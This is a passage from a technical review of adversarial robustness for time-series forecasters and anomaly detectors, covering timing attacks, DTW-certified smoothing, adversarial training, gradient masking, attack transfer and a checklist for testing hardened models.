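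The same three researchers did use fresh examples in a second method, described in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022). Its min-max objective uses a softened version of DTW that takes every pairing into account. Each training recording keeps its own perturbation, which is updated by one gradient step whenever the recording comes up. These networks usually withstood FGSM, PGD and random noise better than networks trained on FGSM or PGD. The tests included no warped attack, so this evidence still doesn't show how well a network trained on fresh warped examples withstands new ones.

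### Timing attacks from outside

Timing attacks can transfer well between networks. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, attacked classifiers that recognise a character from the path of the pen. Each round of their attack deletes the point that most supports the correct answer and inserts a new point midway between two neighbours that matter little. Everything between the two edits moves by one time step, and the drawn character hardly changes. They computed the attack on one CNN and sent the results to other networks once, without feedback. These are the accuracies on Chinese characters:

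| Network | No attack | PGD | Timing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CNN itself | 95.0% | 53.8% | 29.2% |
| A different CNN | 94.8% | 75.2% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 96.5% | 89.7% | 53.6% |
| Transformer | 96.3% | 90.4% | 47.9% |

On handwritten digits, PGD cut the accuracy of the CNN itself to 12.4%, while the timing attack cut it to 25.5%. The timing attack did more damage to the transformer, leaving its accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 92.0% under PGD. The two attacks were limited in different ways, so the comparison is rough. Tamura and colleagues did not test any defence.

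### What changes for forecasters and detectors

A classifier can safely ignore small delays because a late heartbeat is still the same kind of heartbeat, but a forecaster has to predict when things will happen. As Yoon and colleagues point out, when the input moves forward in time, the forecast should move with it. If electricity load rises an hour late one morning, the forecast should be late too. But if an attacker has delayed the readings, the real load is on time, and adversarial training would pair the delayed readings with the on-time outcome. The readings can be identical in both cases, so a forecaster that has only the readings can't get both right. Training against delays would therefore probably lower accuracy on clean data more for a forecaster than it did for these classifiers.

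If an attacker delays every sensor equally, each window is still a real recording of normal operation, so a detector will probably score it as normal. Delaying only a few sensors puts them out of step with the others, which is why Erba's partial replays raised extra alarms. A detector trained to tolerate separate timing shifts in each sensor could miss this mismatch.

### From smoothing to a DTW guarantee

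Training a detector on warped windows would also raise the labelling problem again. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) avoids it with randomised smoothing, which requires no tampered training data. Liu and colleagues describe their method as the first to give an anomaly detector a proven guarantee within a DTW radius.

1. Make 1,000 copies of a 50-step window, add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to each, and run the detector on all of them. The median of the 1,000 anomaly scores is the window's score.
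2. Work out how far tampering could move that median. For changes of size r (the square root of the summed squares), the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.
3. Find the largest r for which this whole range stays on one side of the alarm threshold. No change of size up to r can then hide the anomaly or cause a false alarm.
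4. Convert r into a DTW radius e, chosen so that every series within a DTW distance of e is also within r.

Step 4 uses an envelope made of the highest and lowest readings within four time steps of each point. A series that stays inside the envelope might be just a warped copy of the original, with a DTW distance close to zero. A series that leaves it has a DTW distance of at least the total amount by which it sticks out. Let R be the size of the largest change that fits inside the envelope, and M the largest such change to a single time step. If r is no greater than R, there is no DTW guarantee. Otherwise

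e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

For the series (1, 6, 2, 1), with an envelope of one step either way, R is 8.2 and M is 5. An r of 8 gives no guarantee. An r of 9 gives a DTW radius of 1.2, which is just enough to cover the one-step delay. For the flatter series (1, 2, 2, 1), R is only 2, and an r of 3 gives a DTW radius of 1.4.

Windows that change quickly are therefore the hardest to certify, even though a delay alters them most. The conversion restates the ordinary guarantee in a unit that suits time series better. It adds no protection, since every series within e was already within r. The bound applies to a version of DTW that pairs readings at most four steps apart, so a longer delay can count as a large change.

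### Three detectors on eight datasets

The team tested TimesNet, which is a convolutional network, and the detectors COUTA and DeepSVDDTS, which learn a compact description of normal data and score departures from it. The table shows seven of the 24 combinations, and its last column gives the share of windows with a DTW radius above zero.

| Dataset | Detector | F1, undefended | F1, smoothed | Average DTW radius | Windows with a guarantee |
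|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP satellite | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51% |
| Mars rover | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 56% |
| Servers | DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.255 | 94% |
| Water | TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 99% |
| SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 11% |
| Credit cards | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |
| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 0.351 | 75% |

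Average F1 on clean data rose slightly across the 24 combinations, from 0.67 to 0.69, so Liu, Alpcan and colleagues are right on average to describe the loss as minimal. But F1 fell in 11 of the combinations, twice by more than 0.2.

In the credit-card row, the smoothed model is stable but wrong. Its published F1 of 0.003 is exactly what a detector would get by flagging everything, because only 0.17% of the data is anomalous. Such a detector is useless, even though its output is very hard for an attack to change.

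The F1 scores are also lenient because they use point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomaly as caught if the detector flags any of them. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues call such adjustments heuristic in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector*. In the Mars rover data, 10.7% of readings are anomalous. If each anomaly lasted 100 readings, a detector that flagged 5% of readings at random would score about 0.82, above the smoothed COUTA's 0.706.

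The certified radii are small. Raising a flat stretch of 50 readings by 0.01 each would give a DTW distance of 0.5, more than the average radius in any of the 24 combinations. A few of the largest individual radii also look doubtful. A DTW radius can't exceed the r it comes from, so the published maximum of 2.347 would require estimating the score at roughly the one-in-a-million percentile, which isn't possible with 1,000 noisy copies.

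### A certificate and a measured gain

A certificate covers every change within its radius, however much the attacker knows about the detector, but none outside it. With smoothing, it holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the percentiles are estimated from random copies. A measured gain, such as one from adversarial training, can extend to much larger changes, but it holds only for the attacks tested, and a better attack of the same size can eliminate it.

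The smoothed detectors have results of both kinds. On the satellite data, with σ raised to 1, COUTA's F1 was 0.96 without an attack, and the certificate guaranteed about 0.5 against any attempt to hide anomalies within a DTW distance of 0.2. The team then ran Belkhouja's attack on COUTA at a DTW budget of 1, about 6 to 18 times the average certified radius on these datasets:

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Older smoothing, attacked | New smoothing, attacked |
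|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The headline improvement of 18.7 points is the gap between the two kinds of smoothing on UCR-1. The DTW conversion happens after the detector has made its decision, so it can't have caused the gap. Using a median score is a likelier cause.

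The attack may also have been weak against the smoothed detector. On UCR-1, the smoothed F1 was 0.949 without an attack and 0.948 with one, and on the Mars rover data it was higher under attack. Variation between runs could explain this (the undefended server score is 0.675 in one table and 0.575 in another), but computing the attack on the undefended detector instead of the smoothed one would produce the same pattern.

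The comparison includes no adversarially trained detector, so it doesn't show which defence would hold up better at a budget of 1. More noise widened the certificate but made detection worse. On the server data, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increased COUTA's average radius from 0.083 to 0.456 but cut its F1 from 0.624 to 0.315. Longer windows weakened the guarantee. With 10 readings per window, 93% of the server windows had some guarantee, but with 200 readings only 41% did.

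## Why gains against one attack may not carry over to others

A certificate limits what any attacker can do within its radius. Adversarial training aims for a similar limit without a proof, and there is a good argument that its gains should carry over to attacks nobody used in training. Suppose an attacker picks a change a from the perturbation set S, by whatever method. For any window x with true outcome y,

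L(θ, x + a, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The maximum covers every change in S, including a, so a can't do more damage than the worst of them. This holds whether the attacker found a with gradients, queries, a surrogate model or luck. Adversarial training tries to make the right-hand side small on average. If it succeeds, black-box attackers who stay within S can't do much damage either.

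The limit on worst-case error also applies to attackers with other goals. If the worst-case squared error of a one-step forecast is 4, no attacker confined to S can move the forecast more than 2 away from the true outcome, whatever false value they are aiming for.

Nobody can compute the right-hand side exactly for a large network. PGD finds one change in S, so the loss under PGD belongs on the left. The loss under some other attack belongs there too, and the inequality doesn't determine which loss is larger. An operator needs an upper limit on the worst-case error, but the error measured under an attack is only a lower limit.

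Gains do carry over to other attacks when the search for the worst perturbation is good. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened photo classifier that was 87.3% accurate on clean photos. Under seven steps of PGD, its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack on the classifier itself, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy trained without hardening. The attacks computed on copies were weaker, as expected if the white-box attack, which uses the classifier itself, is close to the strongest possible.

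When a gain fails to carry over, either the training never lowered the true worst case, the test didn't measure that worst case, or the inequality doesn't cover the new attack or data.

### Weak attacks in training

If the attack used in training finds only weak adversarial examples, training lowers the loss on those examples but can leave the maximum loss unchanged. Heinrich and colleagues' attack on wind-power forecasts pushed each forecast further in the direction it already erred, so it missed larger errors in the opposite direction. The attack that Anand and Pappas used in training stops at the first alarm.

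Training can also make the attack weaker. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an image classifier that an earlier team had trained against a single-step attack much like FGSM. Such training can reach a low loss by making the model robust, or by bending the loss surface near each training image so that following the gradient produces a harmless perturbation.

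A forecaster with one input reading might have an error of 6 when the reading is raised by the full budget and an error of 1 when it is lowered by the same amount. If the error rises slightly as the reading starts to fall from its clean value, FGSM follows the gradient there and lowers the reading, which gives an error of only 1. The training loss is then low, even though raising the reading still gives an error of 6. An attacker can find this larger error by taking a small random step before computing the gradient, or by computing the gradient on another network that doesn't have this small irregularity in its loss.

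Both methods worked on the image classifier. These are its error rates beside those of an ordinary classifier of the same design:

| Attack | Ordinary | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step, computed on the classifier itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, computed on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Hardening cut the classifier's error by 43 points under the attack used in training, but by only 7.5 points under the transferred attack. Training made the classifier slightly more resistant to attacks, but it also weakened the attacks computed on it. The hardened classifier had larger gradients than the ordinary one and a sharply curved loss surface, where a single step reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could find, down from 19% before hardening. Examples computed on the hardened classifier also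 did less damage to other networks.

### Masked gradients

The bent loss surface is a case of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for masking in nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found it in seven. They broke six of those completely and one partly. They describe three mechanisms, and each has a likely counterpart in time-series models:

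- A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or the sorting of readings into ranges in the pretrained forecaster Chronos. An attacker can run the model as it is but use a smooth approximation of the step when computing gradients.
- Randomness at prediction time, as in the transformer that randomly varies its attention. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- A long chain of repeated computations, along which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. A defence that cleans its input in many small steps can have this problem, and perhaps a recurrent network with a long window can too. The attacker looks for a different way to write the problem that avoids the chain.

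Masking can undermine adversarial training as well as the test. One of the nine defences converted each pixel into a row of zeros and ones and then trained on an attack adapted to that encoding. Its classifier was 80% accurate under this attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced its accuracy to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for ordinary PGD training without the encoding. In the developers' own black-box test, examples transferred from another network had already cut the accuracy to 67%, which was a sign of the problem.

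Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in Mądry's PGD-trained networks, but they tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found masking in a PGD-trained digit classifier when they instead limited the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares). The first layer had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. Most of a digit image is black, and an attacker with a per-pixel limit can't raise a black pixel above the threshold. An attacker with an overall limit can raise a few, but the gradient stays at zero until they cross, so PGD doesn't find these changes. Mądry's team had used PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at an overall limit of 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients and reduced accuracy to 11.3% at a limit of 2.

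Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, and published results on time series show at least three of them.

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. FGSM beat PGD on the solar forecasters.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. This happened with the pretrained forecaster TimeMoE, with a wind forecaster behind a denoising autoencoder, and with the hardened car-network detectors.
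- A larger budget doesn't do more damage. The loss of the forecaster hardened against a learned attacker fell when the attacker could change five series instead of three.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds damaging inputs that gradient attacks miss.

These signs don't prove masking, because a badly tuned attack, or reusing attacks computed on an older model, would also produce the first three. Their absence doesn't prove that the gradients are sound either. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it isn't sufficient, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

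### Why attacks transfer

Masking protects a model only against attackers who rely on its gradients, and a surrogate supplies other gradients. How well these work depends on how closely the two models agree about each reading. For a linear forecaster with weights w, an attacker who knows the weights can shift the forecast by ε‖w‖₁. An attacker who takes the signs from a surrogate with weights v shifts it by

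ε · ( ‖w‖₁ − 2 · total of |wᵢ| over the readings where the signs of vᵢ and wᵢ differ )

The fragile forecaster from the worked example has weights (2, −1.5, 0.4). An attack built on a surrogate that gets only the last sign wrong still produces 3.1/3.9, or 79%, of the full shift. A surrogate with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets the second sign wrong, and its attack produces 23%. The surrogate needs the right signs on the readings with the largest weights, even if its own weights are inaccurate.

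Attacks tend to transfer between models trained on the same data for the same task. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series classifiers from outside, therefore recommends training the surrogate on the target's own training set and, ideally, giving it a similar design and settings. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks and stronger training attacks make transfer harder, because the gradients of the two networks become less alike. In their tests, attacks computed on a hardened copy cut a hardened network's accuracy by 23 points, while attacks computed on an ordinary copy cut it by about one. A test of a hardened forecaster that uses only unhardened surrogates could therefore miss most of the danger.

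The best white-box attack doesn't always transfer best. When Su and colleagues attacked forecasters of power-transformer temperature, FGSM examples made on one forecaster raised the squared error of three others by 5.7% on average, and PGD examples by 4.1%. Tramèr's team also found that single-step attacks transferred best between image classifiers. Extra steps probably fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate model that the target doesn't share.

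### Attacks outside the perturbation set

The inequality covers only changes in S. A new attack can fall outside S by exceeding the training budget, having a different shape, shifting readings in time, or altering an input that was not perturbed in training. Mądry's digit classifier stayed accurate against attacks with budgets up to the 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that.

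Robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to a change of a different shape. Suppose a fault raises one strong sensor from 0 to 10 and each of 100 weak sensors from 0 to 0.2. A detector could raise an alarm when the strong sensor reads above 5, or when the weak sensors' total is above 10. An attacker who can move every sensor by 0.2 can reduce the weak total from 20 to 0 and hide the fault from a detector that uses it, but the strong sensor still reads 9.8. An attacker who can move only one sensor, by 9.8, can hide the fault from a detector that uses the strong sensor, but can't bring the weak total below 10.2.

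Using both sets of sensors doesn't solve the problem. If an attacker lowers the strong sensor by 9.8 during a fault, every sensor reads 0.2. If an attacker raises every sensor by 0.2 during normal operation, the readings are the same, so no detector can be right in both cases. Tramèr and Boneh prove a noisy version of this for a simple statistical model. In their model, no classifier can average a lower error rate across the two kinds of attack than one that always gives the same answer.

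Real data isn't always so unforgiving. Tramèr and Boneh also trained photo classifiers on both kinds of attack, either by using all the adversarial examples for each photo or by using only the most damaging one. They then counted a photo as correct only if the classifier withstood every kind of attack on it:

| Training | Box and total-change attacks | Box attacks and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Box attacks only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
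| The most damaging example of either kind | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on box attacks alone gave 71.0% accuracy under box attacks but very little protection against other kinds. Training on both box and total-change attacks recovered most of the loss, but accuracy was still about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attack types. An attacker can also combine types. A smaller rotation combined with smaller pixel changes cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though the classifier had trained on both rotations and pixel changes.

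More recent work finds that gains carry over within a family of attacks but much less beyond it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports on a spam filter trained to withstand inserted characters. On five unseen attacks of the same kind, it came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on all the attacks. The gap was 4.0 points when the attacker reordered text and 19.8 when the attacker swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets.

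*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It compares 240 ways to fine-tune image classifiers against box attacks, and tests them on six datasets against attacks with other size limits and against blur, noise and snow. With full fine-tuning, the average correlation between model rankings on different kinds of change was 0.795, so models that ranked high on one kind tended to rank high on the others. But rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the gain carries over, because every model could lose 30 points on a new attack without changing the ranking. The average also includes clean images and the attack used in training. For small networks, the average correlation was only 0.611, and many forecasters are far smaller than these networks.

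In the closest test on time series, PGD training gave little protection against warped recordings. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes updating a hardened model as new attacks appear, rather than trying to anticipate every attack. This approach depends on someone detecting the new attacks.

### Stored examples and changed data

Testing a model on stored adversarial examples measures its robustness only to an attacker with an out-of-date copy of the model, and training on stored examples has a similar weakness. Athalye and colleagues tested an image classifier whose developers had generated examples with iterative attacks on one model, then trained a second model on the original data, those stored examples, and new single-step examples. This classifier reached 16% accuracy under attack, while PGD training gave over 70% at the same attack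 budget. The single-step examples may have contributed to the low accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using stored examples.

Training on adversarial examples from other models helps against attackers who lack access to the model being defended. Tramèr and colleagues trained a larger classifier partly on examples from fixed networks, so that its training could not weaken the examples. Its highest error under transferred attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, and its error on clean images was 20.2%, but iterative white-box attacks still worked. A version of this classifier led the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The final winner, which used a new denoising method, averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks but was only 11.8% accurate against some of them. A rival that randomly altered each image before passing it to the Tramèr team's classifier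 was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack.

Robustness can also fail when the data change. Adversarial training minimizes the average worst-case loss over windows like those in the training record. If a factory opens or the meters change, the model will meet different windows, on which training did not minimize that loss. Even without such a change, robustness can fail to extend to new examples. The photo classifiers that scored 61.1% and 65.7% above had reached 100% on their training photos. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that a new form of adversarial training improves robustness to unfamiliar image corruptions more than older forms do, but this is weak evidence about forecasting for a power grid whose customers have changed their habits.

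### The nine studies, sorted by cause

The table groups the main hardening studies from the earlier sections by the most likely reason their gains might not carry over. "Seen" means the published results show the problem, and "likely" means they suggest it.

| Study | Weak training attack | Masked gradients | Attack outside S | Stored test examples | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | seen | untested | untested | ruled out | partly ruled out |
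| Traffic and electricity through related series | likely | untested | unclear | unclear | untested |
| Electricity load with an alarm | likely | untested | untested | unclear | untested |
| Household electricity and hard disks | untested | untested | untested | likely | untested |
| Car networks | untested | unclear | untested | likely | likely |
| Patient monitoring | untested | untested | untested | likely | partly ruled out |
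| Household power surges | untested | untested | partly ruled out | ruled out | partly ruled out |
| Water treatment | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Detector with a timing certificate | ruled out | ruled out | unclear | ruled out | ruled out |

The certified detector's guarantee applies only within the certified radius, but there it holds regardless of which attack is used. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues can also compute a new certificate for each window as it arrives, so changed data can shrink the radius or make the detection wrong but can't make the certificate false.

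The patient-monitoring attacks count as stored examples because the team computed them on the prediction model, not the detector. The household surges don't depend on any model, so they can't go out of date. They were also mostly much larger than the changes used in training. The water-plant team didn't attack its retrained classifiers.

Masking is the most neglected cause. Apart from the certified detector study, none of these studies ran a query attack against its hardened model, and only the car study tried surrogate attacks. This matters because, in a separate test, a hardened wind-turbine forecaster did worse than an undefended one under surrogate attacks with small budgets.

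### What an adequate test contains

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a long checklist for testing defences, written mainly for image classifiers. A reasonable test for a hardened forecaster or detector would go like this.

1. Freeze the complete system, including any filter, alarm or second detector, and compute every attack on it afresh. If a step blocks the gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation. If the system is random, average over many draws.
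2. Run PGD from many starting points, and double the number of steps until the damage stops growing. On Mądry's digit classifier, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. For a forecaster, push the forecast up as well as down.
3. Sweep the budget from well below the training value to the point where the model fails completely. If a larger budget appears to do less damage, the attack has failed.
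4. Attack with queries alone, and state how many. If this does more damage than PGD, suspect masking.
5. Train surrogates on the same data, including one of the same design with the same hardening, and transfer single-step as well as iterative attacks from them.
6. Include an attack of a kind absent from the training, such as scaling every reading by the same factor, a slow drift or a delay. BIM and PGD are too alike to count as different kinds.
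7. Repeat the test on a later period or another site, and report errors or false alarms on clean data beside every result.

The results should give the worst error across attacks for each window, not just the average error for each attack. Suppose one attack causes errors of 10 and 2 on two windows, and another causes errors of 2 and 10. Each attack averages 6, but an attacker who can choose between them for each window can cause an error of 10 on both.

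Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a defence can pass every check and still fail. They advise testers to look for the particular weakness of each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to do this for thirteen published defences. The testers read each paper and its code, guessed why the defence might fail, and built an attack around that guess. For example, the obvious guess about a detector that compares the shapes of forecasts is that it will miss an attack that leaves the shape unchanged.
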